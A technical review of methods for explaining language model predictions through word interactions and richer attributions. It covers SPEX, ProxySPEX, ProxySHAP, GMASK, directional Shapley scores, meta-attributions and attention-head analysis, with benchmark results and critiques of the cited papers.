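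A model can be sparse in one representation and not in the other. If it responds only to a complete phrase of ten words, it has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. A search for a few large Fourier terms would miss the phrase. Most random maskings would miss it too, because when each word has an even chance of being masked, the phrase remains intact in only one text out of 1,024 on average.

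### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX fixes its masked texts in advance. For each round, it draws eight random sets of words. Each of the 256 possible selections of these sets defines a masked text that keeps a word if it belongs to an odd number of the selected sets. The model runs on all 256 masked texts, and a small Fourier transform turns the outputs into 256 sums. Every Fourier coefficient of the full text contributes to exactly one of these sums, depending on whether each of the eight sets contains an odd or an even number of the words in its tuple.

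With 100 words, each sum contains an enormous number of coefficients. But under the sparsity assumption, nearly all of them are close to zero, so many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then has to determine which tuple that coefficient belongs to.

To do this, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of words flipped, so that those previously kept are masked and vice versa. Each coefficient keeps its size but changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the tuple's words. Flipping one word at a time would therefore identify any tuple, but a text of 100 words would need 100 repetitions. SPEX needs only 40 because it chooses the flipped sets with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications.

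The code also tolerates some misread signs. In the basic version, decoding succeeds if the number of words in the tuple plus the number of misread signs is at most five. A triple can therefore be decoded with up to two misread signs, but a tuple of five words requires every sign to be correct. A refinement tries the likely alternatives when a sum is close to zero, because its sign is then unreliable.

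Sometimes two large coefficients fall in the same sum, so SPEX runs the procedure three times with different random sets. Coefficients that share a sum in one run may be separate in another. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three runs, which may leave another coefficient alone in a sum. It repeats this until it finds no new coefficients.

Explaining a 100-word text takes $3\times256\times41=31{,}488$ model runs, counting the unflipped round. The number of runs grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. This is feasible for a small model, but explaining one thousand-word prompt requires feeding the model about 43 million words.

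### How well the explanations fit

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews. In the other two, a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters answered 100 questions from DROP, which require steps such as adding or sorting facts from a paragraph, and 100 from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several Wikipedia articles. The units of explanation were words for the film reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA.

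They measured surrogate fit ($R^2$) on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. The table compares SPEX with the better of two single-score methods, LIME and Banzhaf values, and with the highest-order Faith-Banzhaf index they could compute.

| Task and length | SPEX | Best single-score fit | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
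| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | not feasible |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

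SPEX fits better than single scores in every row, but its lead ranges from 0.49 down to 0.04. On medium-length HotpotQA inputs, scoring all the pairs fits slightly better than SPEX. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when there are too many tuples to list.

Comparing with LIME and Banzhaf values is fairer than comparing with SHAP because, as Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values aren't designed to predict the output for masked texts. SHAP would have been much easier to beat, with an $R^2$ of −17.31 on the longest reviews.

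The results partly support the sparsity assumption. For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of only 82 Fourier coefficients, fewer than the number of words, and still reproduced 71 per cent of the variation. But the fit gets steadily worse as reviews get longer. The unexplained variation might come from thousands of small effects or from a few large ones that SPEX missed, and $R^2$ doesn't show which. DistilBERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so it may not have processed many of the words in the longest reviews.

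*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also relies on sparsity. It reports an empirical check that interactions in large language models are sparse and cites SPEX as a practical way to find them, but notes that exact extraction still takes a lot of computation in theory. The evidence is therefore incomplete for long texts, where checking every possible interaction is impossible.

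### What the tuples showed

In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-score methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX finds that the two words act together as a double negative.

A longer example comes from HotpotQA, a dataset in which people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one input of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest triple was exactly the three marked sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf of order 3, with fewer runs. Kang and colleagues didn't include single-score methods in this comparison, so it doesn't show that an ordinary ranking would have missed the sentences. Unlike a ranking, though, the triple indicates that the model used them in combination.

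One case is a modified trolley problem. In the classic version, pulling a lever diverts a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain a muscle. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. It gave the wrong answer, "false", 92.1 per cent of the time.

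SHAP attributed the model's error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that these words evoke the original problem and that the model may have overfitted to it.

In a follow-up test described in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect on the answer, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate to near zero. This is better evidence than a high surrogate fit, because an edit based on the explanation worked. It would be more convincing with a control that replaced a different set of four words, since changing four words alters the prompt more than changing two.

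The smaller Llama model also failed on this puzzle, with 11.8 per cent accuracy, but apparently for different reasons. SPEX gave negative scores to many individual words in the last sentence, which warns about the physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though the warning is another reason to give the correct answer. The useful clue here came largely from the scores for single words, although SPEX also found an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet".

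### A cheap model in place of the expensive one

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions form a hierarchy, meaning that if a tuple has a large Fourier coefficient, so do the smaller tuples inside it.

They first checked for this hierarchy on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using SPEX explanations with an $R^2$ above 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one word or image patch at a time from the tuple and counted how often the smaller tuple's coefficient was also among the largest. The average was consistently above 80 per cent. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller tuple to have one of the largest coefficients, gave lower results that were still evidence of a hierarchy.

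Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation. The model that responds only to three words together has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient but eight Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of the three words, all of size ⅛. The hierarchy is perfect even though no smaller tuple affects the output by itself. The finding is useful for designing a search, but it doesn't imply that the parts of an important phrase are important separately.

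ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the language model on the masked texts, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. A decision tree checks whether particular words are present, one after another, and ends in a number. Boosting adds many trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Trees suit a hierarchy because they grow one check at a time. A tree can easily pick up the effect of "bad" when "not" is present if checking for "not" already improves its predictions.

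The trained trees are the proxy, and running them takes almost no compute. Their Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly, from the bottom up. For "not bad", suppose the tree checks for "not" and then for "bad". If "not" is absent, the outputs are 0 without "bad" and −2 with it. Half their sum is −1, the coefficient of the empty set on this branch, and half their difference is 1, the coefficient of "bad". If "not" is present, the outputs are −1 without "bad" and 1 with it, so the coefficients are 0 and −1.

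The same rule then combines the branches. Half the sum of −1 and 0 gives −½ for the empty set, and half their difference gives −½ for "not". Half the sum of 1 and −1 gives 0 for "bad", and half their difference gives 1 for the pair. These are the coefficients from the direct calculation.

ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the complete set. ProxySPEX can then adjust the values of the kept coefficients by regression on the original outputs. It converts them into tuple scores as SPEX does. However, the *ProxySPEX* appendix prints the Banzhaf interaction formula as $-2F(T)$, which is correct only for single words. For "not bad" it would give −2 instead of 4.

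### What the proxy gains and what it misses

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 units. The review model was again DistilBERT. For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text names Llama models with eight billion parameters, but its appendix describes the three-billion-parameter one, so it isn't clear which produced the results.

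The number of runs varied between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units. ProxySPEX's surrogate fit was about 15 to 25 per cent better than that of LASSO, a linear regression that gives each unit a single score and sets unhelpful scores to zero. The gap widened with more runs because LASSO stopped improving. For film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs, but it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model.

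The method works for anything one can switch off. In one case study, Butler and colleagues searched for attention heads that Llama 3.1 could do without when answering questions about American history. They studied 96 heads at a time, from three layers, and measured the accuracy for 5,000 random subsets. The model kept more of its accuracy on new questions when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove than when they used LASSO's scores for individual heads. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more prominent in the deeper layers. Another case study examined images in a training set and distinguished those that duplicated each other from those that helped only in combination.

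ProxySPEX works poorly when the hierarchy is absent. In a simulation with ten random interactions, each among exactly five inputs with no smaller tuples, the boosted trees performed poorly. If splitting on the first input doesn't improve a tree's prediction by itself, the training algorithm has no basis for choosing that split. Butler and colleagues accept that when the proxy fits badly, its interactions may not represent those of the model.

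*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called ProxySHAP. Because interaction indices are linear, a tuple's score in the language model equals its score in the proxy plus its score in the residual, which is the difference between the two models. ProxySHAP calculates the proxy score exactly and estimates the residual score from the same masked texts. It also computes interactions from trees quickly, even when the trees are deep.

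The correction doesn't always help. For interactions of order $k$ in a text of $n$ words, the variance of the residual estimate can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$, and it is only inversely proportional to the number of masked texts. Keeping it small for triples in a text of 100 words would require many more than 10,000 masked texts. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. For longer inputs, leaving the proxy's bias uncorrected is often more accurate.

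Across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX with both small and large numbers of runs. A plain regression with interaction terms was competitive with the trees and sometimes beat them, so a hierarchy isn't always necessary. But Thies and colleagues could calculate the true scores by brute force only for inputs of up to 25 units. Their checks on larger inputs relied mostly on models with a special structure, such as trees, or on indirect measures of fit. The accuracy of tuple scores for long prompts to large language models is therefore still largely untested.

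### Which output is the explanation about?

A classifier produces one score for each category, so $v$ is easy to define. A generative model produces a series of words, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning here until one has specified five things:

- which number the scores explain, such as a probability or its logarithm
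- what stays fixed while the scores are computed
- which output is the target, such as one word or the whole answer
- how the model generates its text
- which parts of the input may receive a score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive a score, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay in the input but can't receive a score, the credit goes mainly to "black". Both explanations are correct, but only the second shows where the word's meaning comes from.

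Nguyen calls confusing the two the self-attribution fallacy. For instance, someone might investigate a false statement in a summary and find that the summary's preceding words have the highest scores. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the source document wasn't responsible.

Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 factual questions, using OLMoE, an open language model. When all tokens could receive scores, the model's generated tokens got 29 per cent of the total and the question got 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the chat format. Excluding the generated tokens also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the two rankings. Switching from the probability of a generated token to its logarithm had a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.47.

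These experiments used single scores, but changing the scale can create or remove an interaction, as it can for a classifier. Suppose that the probability of "chien" is 0.9 if "dog" is in the prompt and 0.1 if it isn't, and that "noir" depends on "black" in the same way. With the other French words fixed, the probability of producing both words is 0.81 with the full prompt, 0.09 if one English word is missing and 0.01 if both are. The interaction between "dog" and "black" is $0.81-0.09-0.09+0.01=0.64$. On the logarithmic scale it is zero, because the logarithms of the two probabilities add up. A large tuple score may therefore result only from multiplying the probabilities of two independent words.

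For question answering, SPEX measures, on the logarithmic scale, how likely the model is to produce its original answer from each masked prompt. *ProxySPEX* is less clear. Its main text uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the answer, but its appendix uses the logarithm of perplexity, which would give different interactions.

Many commercial models return only text. For these, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, have the model write a new answer to each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. They call any function that turns the output into a number a scalarizer. For a small summarization model, rankings based on text similarity had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on the log probability of the original summary. This is expected under Nguyen's criteria, because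 scoring the original answer and generating a new one are different questions.

It is also hard to tell which explanation of a long answer is right. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls evaluation in open-ended generation "inherently ill-posed" because nobody has a definitive record of which inputs the model used. As a simpler test, it gives a model a list of separate facts about a person and asks for a biography based strictly on them. The likely source of each statement is then much clearer, although the model may still draw on what it already knows.

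### Scoring sentences first

Starting with larger units can also reduce the computation. MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores paragraphs or sentences, selects a few with the highest scores, and splits only those into phrases or words. The final explanation might therefore give most sentences one score each and score individual words only in the top three sentences.

For a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, removing each word in turn takes 1,001 model runs, including one for the full text. Removing each sentence in turn takes 41. Splitting three of the sentences into words then leaves 75 words and 37 whole sentences to score, which takes at most another 113 runs. The saving is greater for tuples, since 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs, while the 75 selected words form 2,775.

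MExGen scores individual units rather than tuples. It can compute these scores by simple removal, a version of LIME that masks only a few units at once, or a local version of the Shapley value. With each method, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on summarization and question answering by removing up to 20 per cent of the text, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and measuring how much the output changed. The LIME version beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method for long texts, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, it scored 56.4 against 38.5. It also beat the rankings that language models produced when asked which parts of the input had mattered. For DeepSeek-V3, the scores were 12.7 against 10.5 on one set of news summaries and 14.1 against 13.5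 on another. These comparisons don't show how much scoring sentences first helps, because the methods also differ in how they split the text and calculate the scores.

The selection step gives each sentence a single score, so it can miss duplicated facts. If two sentences in a document state the same fact, both may get a removal score near zero, so neither is split into words, even though the answer depends on the fact. SPEX and ProxySPEX can use whole sentences as units, as they did for HotpotQA. Running one of them before the selection could reveal the interaction between the two sentences, so both would go on to the next stage.

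## What can several values per word express?

An explanation can also convey more information by giving each word several values instead of scoring tuples. These values can come from the contexts the word appears in, the classes the model chooses among, the groups that words belong to, or the heads of an attention layer. The information they provide depends on their source, and some provide none about how words interact.

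### The same word in different company

For "not bad", the most direct choice is to report each word's effect alone and its effect once the other word is present.

| Word | Alone | With the other word | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| "bad" | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Keeping the two numbers separate shows that "bad" counts against the film on its own but in its favour after "not", which the average does not show. The two numbers differ by 4 for each word, and this difference is the pair's interaction score. With only two words, this explanation loses no information.

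A longer text offers many more contexts. The simplest option is to keep only the two extremes, where the rest of the text is either entirely masked or entirely present. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* lists both among the existing ways to compute a single score, so only reporting them together would be new. This takes $2n+2$ runs of the model for $n$ words, or 42 for a twenty-word sentence, which is a tenth of what Archipelago needs to search all pairs.

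A word's effect alone and its effect when all other words are present can both be 0 even if the word matters in between. Suppose a model classifies a review as negative when at least two of its three insults are present. Adding an insult then changes the verdict only when exactly one other insult is present, so both of its values are 0, like those of a word that never affects the verdict. One could therefore report a word's average effect for each number of other words present, which gives 0, 1 and 0 here. The mean of these is the Shapley value of ⅓. This requires $n$ numbers per word, or 400 in total for a twenty-word sentence.

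Even then, the explanation doesn't show which other word a word interacts with. Suppose a review contains "not bad, hardly slow", and a model adds 1 for "not" with "bad" and 1 for "hardly" with "slow". A second model wrongly adds 1 for "not" with "slow" and 1 for "hardly" with "bad". In both models, every word adds 0 when alone and 1 when the other three are present. The averages for the contexts in between also agree, so distinguishing the models requires a score for the pair.

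### One score for each class

A model that sorts news into several topics has an output for each topic, so an explanation can give each word a score for each topic. In an invented example, "shares" might add 0.5 to the probability of business and subtract 0.3 from sport and 0.2 from world affairs. The three scores sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. For a sentiment classifier with two classes, the second score is therefore the first with its sign reversed.

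Class scores help identify which topic a word supports, but each score is still an average over contexts. In "not bad", the word "bad" gets 0 for both "positive" and "negative", so the scores don't show that "not" reverses its effect.

Attention can also provide class scores. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to that weight. They set negative gradients to zero, so a word can support a class but cannot count against it.

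### GMASK and groups of words

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, give each word a value for every group it might belong to. Their method, GMASK, is for models that compare two texts, where the important words often stand in different texts. It learns two sets of numbers. Word $i$ has a probability $\phi_i(g)$ of belonging to each of $t$ groups, and each group has an importance $\psi(g)$. The importances sum to one. The word's score combines them:

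$$\theta_i=\sum_{g=1}^{t}\phi_i(g)\,\psi(g)$$

Suppose there are two groups, with importances of 0.9 and 0.1. If "guitar" belongs to the first with probability 0.8, its score is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. If "man" belongs to the first with probability 0.1, its score is 0.18.

All groups start out equally likely and equally important. In each training step, GMASK draws a group for every word and then draws one group to keep. It blanks out the embeddings of all the other words and runs the model on what is left. If the prediction changes, GMASK adjusts the probabilities to make such a draw less likely. A word's score is thus the probability that it survives the masking. The full objective is to minimise

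$$L(y,\tilde y)-10\,(H_1+H_2)+H_G$$

where $L$ measures how far the output on the masked text, $\tilde y$, departs from the original prediction $y$. The entropies $H_1$ and $H_2$ are large when the words of each text are spread evenly over the groups, which encourages every group to include words from both. The entropy $H_G$ is small when only one or a few groups are important.

Before GMASK runs, a simpler version called IMASK, which learns one mask probability per word and has no groups, selects the ten most important words. The number of groups in GMASK equals the number of selected words in whichever text has fewer. The number of values grows with $nt$, compared with $n^2$ for scoring all pairs. Chen and colleagues call GMASK model-agnostic, but the training step as they describe it needs gradients through the model, so it wouldn't work with a service that returns only answers.

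In one example, a model predicts whether "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" contradicts "a man playing banjo on the floor". IMASK ranks "man" and "a" among its top four words, while GMASK selects "guitar" and "banjo". For two questions about Vikings, one with "horned helmets" and one with "horns on their helmets", GMASK is the only one of five methods whose top four words include both "horned" and "horns".

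The experiments, from 2021, used BERT and a smaller attention network on one natural language inference dataset (e-SNLI) and three paraphrase datasets. The first measure is the average drop in the predicted class's probability as the one to ten most important words are removed. The second, the degradation score, compares removing the most important words first with removing the least important words first. Higher is better for both. These are the results for BERT.

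| Dataset | Fall, IMASK | Fall, GMASK | Degradation, IMASK | Degradation, GMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.292 | 0.319 | 0.369 | 0.576 |
| Quora | 0.232 | 0.309 | 0.303 | 0.726 |
| QQP | 0.139 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.707 |
| MRPC | 0.130 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.533 |

IMASK is the fairest comparison because it also learns masks, and GMASK, which adds groups, beats it in every row. The top four words from GMASK were enough for BERT to repeat its prediction about 80 per cent of the time, except on MRPC, whose sentences are twice as long. For the smaller network, GMASK beat IMASK on both measures, but its lead on the first measure was at most 0.037. A different single-score method also produced a larger fall in probability than GMASK did on QQP and MRPC.

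All these tests use $\theta_i$, a single number per word. They suggest that learning in groups produces a better single-score explanation, but not that the groups are right. Two words may share a group because the model's prediction depends on both, or because the objective rewards an even spread. The values also can't be negative, so if GMASK grouped "not" and "bad", it would show that they belong together but not that one reverses the other.

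### Scores with a direction

A word can instead have one value for every other word in the text. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, this value is the part of the Shapley value that comes from the orders in which the other word is already present. For word $i$ given word $j$,

$$E_{i\mid j}=\sum_{\substack{S\ni j\\ i\notin S}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

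"Bad" joins after "not" in half of the orders and adds 2 when it does, so its score given "not" is 1. "Not" joins after "bad" in the other half and adds 3, so its score given "bad" is 1.5.

The asymmetry between the two scores measures which word has more effect when the other is absent, because subtracting one formula from the other leaves only terms in which exactly one of the two words is present. "Not" contributes −1 alone and "bad" −2, and half of that gap is the 0.5 between the two scores. The asymmetry therefore doesn't show that "bad" acts on "not" more than "not" acts on "bad". A purely additive model that gives "not" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0 also produces an asymmetry, of ½ against 0, although its words don't interact at all.

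The scores do show redundancy well. A score near zero suggests that one word adds little once the other is present, unless positive and negative effects in different contexts have cancelled out. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* tests this by masking words that the scores mark as redundant. On IMDB reviews, masking these words left all of the recurrent network's predictions unchanged, while masking the words that made them redundant left only 54 per cent unchanged. The comparison is uneven, though, because the redundant words made up 3.5 per cent of the text and the others 96.5 per cent.

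Sampling took 207 seconds to compute these scores for a review of up to 400 words, while a slightly less accurate approximation took 1.9 seconds. Pairs don't require a separate search, because every sampled order already shows which words came before which.

Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, wanted a directional score that isolates the interaction between two words. They take a word's effect with the other word present and subtract its effect with the other word absent. For "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT classified as negative, they report 0.044 for "not" given "might" and 0.015 for "might" given "not". They interpret "not" as the more informative word.

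The formula can't support that reading, because for two single words the subtraction gives their joint effect, which is the same whichever word you start from. In "not bad", that effect is 4, which the formula multiplies by one half to get 2. The published difference must come from something else, most likely the random sampling used to estimate the scores.

Lu and colleagues also ranked words by these scores and deleted the top 20 per cent. On short film reviews, this lowered BERT's probability by 0.193, compared with 0.106 for Archipelago, the next-best method. If the exact scores have no direction, direction can't explain the advantage. The choice of what replaces the deleted words may explain some of it. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the drop was 0.166 with blank tokens and 0.429 with randomly sampled words.

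### Attributions of attributions

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, offer a more general way to split up a word's score. They treat the score itself as the output to explain. To explain the score $\phi_i$ of word $i$, they keep that word in the text, mask the others in different combinations, and recompute the score each time. The Shapley value of word $j$ in this new game is its meta-attribution $\varphi_{j\to i}$, its influence on the score of word $i$. What remains when all the other words are masked is the word's own effect, $\varphi_{i\to i}$, and the parts add up:

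$$\phi_i=\varphi_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\varphi_{j\to i}$$

If the score is a Shapley value, "bad" scores −2 when "not" is masked and 0 when "not" is present. The score of 0 splits into −2 from "bad" itself and +2 from the presence of "not". The score of 1 for "not" splits into −1 and +2. This is a simple solution to the problem with the heatmap because it keeps the familiar score and shows which parts of it cancelled. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) similarly describes a word's contribution as its individual importance plus all asymmetric interactions involving it.

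The two influences are equal because this version is symmetric by design, as Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that each word's own effect and the sum of the two influences are the Shapley-Taylor scores of order 2. So for Shapley values, meta-attributions are a different way of presenting existing pair scores.

Gradient methods can produce a real asymmetry. The paper's example is $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$, where integrated gradients gives one third of the interaction to the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$ and two thirds to the reverse. However, if each input is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is masked, then $x_2^2=x_2$, and the function has the same outputs as $x_1+x_1x_2$, for which the two influences are equal. The asymmetry comes from the function's behaviour at values between 0 and 1, which don't correspond to any text, so a reader probably can't learn anything about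 the words from it.

The method's main practical advantage is that it works with any score that can be recomputed on a masked text. Baniecki and colleagues apply it to AttnLRP in a transformer with 760 parameters that adds and subtracts integers. In one sum, the minus sign contributed +5.38 to the number's attribution, and the number contributed −1.95 to the minus sign's attribution. They also applied the method to Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, using a prompt about a vegan recipe. AttnLRP alone emphasised "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", and the meta-attributions added links such as that between "honey" and "butter".

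The paper describes its language-model part as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. It measures how often the method recovers pairs that people had labelled as interacting, which is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness. The stronger evidence comes from models that match captions to images. The test combines four pictures in a grid and measures how much of the interaction falls between each object's name and its own picture. Attention alone scored 0.25, the chance level, while an existing second-order gradient method scored 0.86 and the paper's meta-attributions scored 0.90.

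### How many numbers replace a table of pairs?

An explanation with $k$ values for each of $n$ words has $kn$ numbers, while a table of all pairs has $n(n-1)/2$. For twenty words with two values each, the explanation has 40 numbers and the table has 190. The explanation stops being smaller than the table at about ten values per word for twenty words, and at about fifty for a hundred words.

Whether the shorter explanation can replace the table depends on the pattern of interactions. Suppose that "not" reverses any of several adjectives in a sentence, with an interaction of 4 each time, and that no other words interact. Give every word a value $a$ for how strongly it reverses others and a value $b$ for how readily others reverse it. "Not" gets $a=4$ and $b=0$, and each adjective gets $a=0$ and $b=1$. The rule

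$$w_{ij}=a_ib_j+b_ia_j$$

then reproduces every pair score, however many adjectives there are.

This works because the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. In general, if a table has rank at most $k$, then $k$ values per word are enough to reproduce it. We compute each entry by multiplying the two words' matching values and adding or subtracting the products. We can choose the diagonal entries freely to reduce the rank, since a word doesn't form a pair with itself.

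The opposite happens when twenty words interact only in ten separate pairs. The rank can't be lower than ten, so the compressed version needs 200 numbers, more than the full table. A plain list of the ten pairs would be far shorter than either.

A word's value alone and its value with all the others present are not a compression of this kind. If no interaction involves more than two words, the difference between these two values is the sum of the word's row in the table. For "not bad, hardly slow", every row sums to 1 in both models, so the two values couldn't identify which words interact.

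Transformers use a similar compression. An attention head computes a raw score for each pair of tokens from their query and key vectors, which have 64 numbers each in the standard BERT. But the resulting table of scores determines how the head distributes its attention, which is different from how two words affect the output.

### Reading attention heads separately

BERT has 144 attention heads. Even counting only the attention from its special classification token, there are 2,880 weights for twenty words, fifteen times the number of word pairs. The extra numbers would be useful if the heads had distinct roles, and some do. *Logion* (2023) cites earlier work that found BERT heads whose strongest attention tends to follow particular grammatical relations. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that one head in a model's first layer attends mostly to the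 nearest tokens and another mainly to the current token.

A distinct role doesn't establish that a head matters to a given prediction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) provides better evidence. Its method, AT2, removes random sets of tokens from training examples, measures how the model's output changes, and learns one coefficient per head for predicting those changes. For a new text, it only combines the attention weights using these coefficients. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove tokens from every new text, with a fraction of the computation, even where averaging over heads was quite inaccurate. Using its scores to cut unimportant passages also improved answers on HotpotQA. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes the same approach to images. It predicts the effect of blocking an image region from 1,152 attention values, one for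 each head in each layer.

Averaging therefore discards useful information. However, both methods combine the heads into a single score before anyone sees the explanation, so they support using separate heads as inputs to that score but don't show that a person should read them one by one.

Reading them one by one has two further problems besides the mixing of context in each token's representation. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the fact that the heads' joint contribution to token $i$ is a sum:

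$$\sum_j\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,x_j$$

The attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ multiplies a vector that the head has transformed with its own matrices. A large weight on a tiny vector has little effect, and the contributions of two heads can cancel. ALTI first adds up the heads' contributions and includes the part of the representation that bypasses attention. It then measures how close each token's total contribution is to the layer's output, and multiplies the results across layers.

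For BERT on short film reviews, removing the words ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.317. The average drop was 0.223 for integrated gradients and 0.074 for attention rollout, which tracks attention weights through the layers without using the vectors. On IMDB, the drop was 0.308 for ALTI and 0.09 for rollout.

The other problem is that a head's weights may not be unique. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, build on an earlier proof that many different sets of weights can give a head exactly the same output if the text is long enough (more than 65 tokens for BERT). Their solution, efficient attention, removes the component of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. Sets of weights that give the same output then become identical, which Naim and Asher consider necessary for using attention as an explanation. In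 small networks without a full transformer, the efficient weights gave nearly the same predictions as the original weights.

The remedy makes the weights unique, but some of them can be negative, which Naim and Asher claim to prove is impossible. Take three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, with attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The output is 0.03. Efficient attention gives weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, which also sum to one and produce the same output. A reader can't interpret −0.15 as a share of attention, and the second token now seems important although its attention weight was only 0.01.

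Gradients are a more practical way to decide how much each head's weights should count. On short film reviews, removing the words that Eggen and colleagues ranked highest by total attention lowered BERT's probability by 0.072. The drop grew to 0.134 when they counted only attention from the classification token, and to 0.227 when they also multiplied those weights by their gradients, about the same as SHAP's 0.219. Eggen and colleagues also compared attention with Shapley interaction scores for selected sentences. The raw weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the pair scores, while the gradients correlated more strongly and in more heads and layers.

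## Are the richer explanations more faithful?

The most common tests of faithfulness remove words from a text and measure how the output changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, introduced two of them. Let $R$ be the set of words that an explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when one deletes these words, and sufficiency is the fall when one deletes everything else:

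$$\text{comp}(R)=f(x_N)-f(x_{N\setminus R}),\qquad \text{suff}(R)=f(x_N)-f(x_R)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the words, and low sufficiency, because the words are enough to produce it. Researchers usually average over several sizes of $R$. Both tests are still standard for large language models. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), on the effects of pruning attention layers, applies them to the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens.

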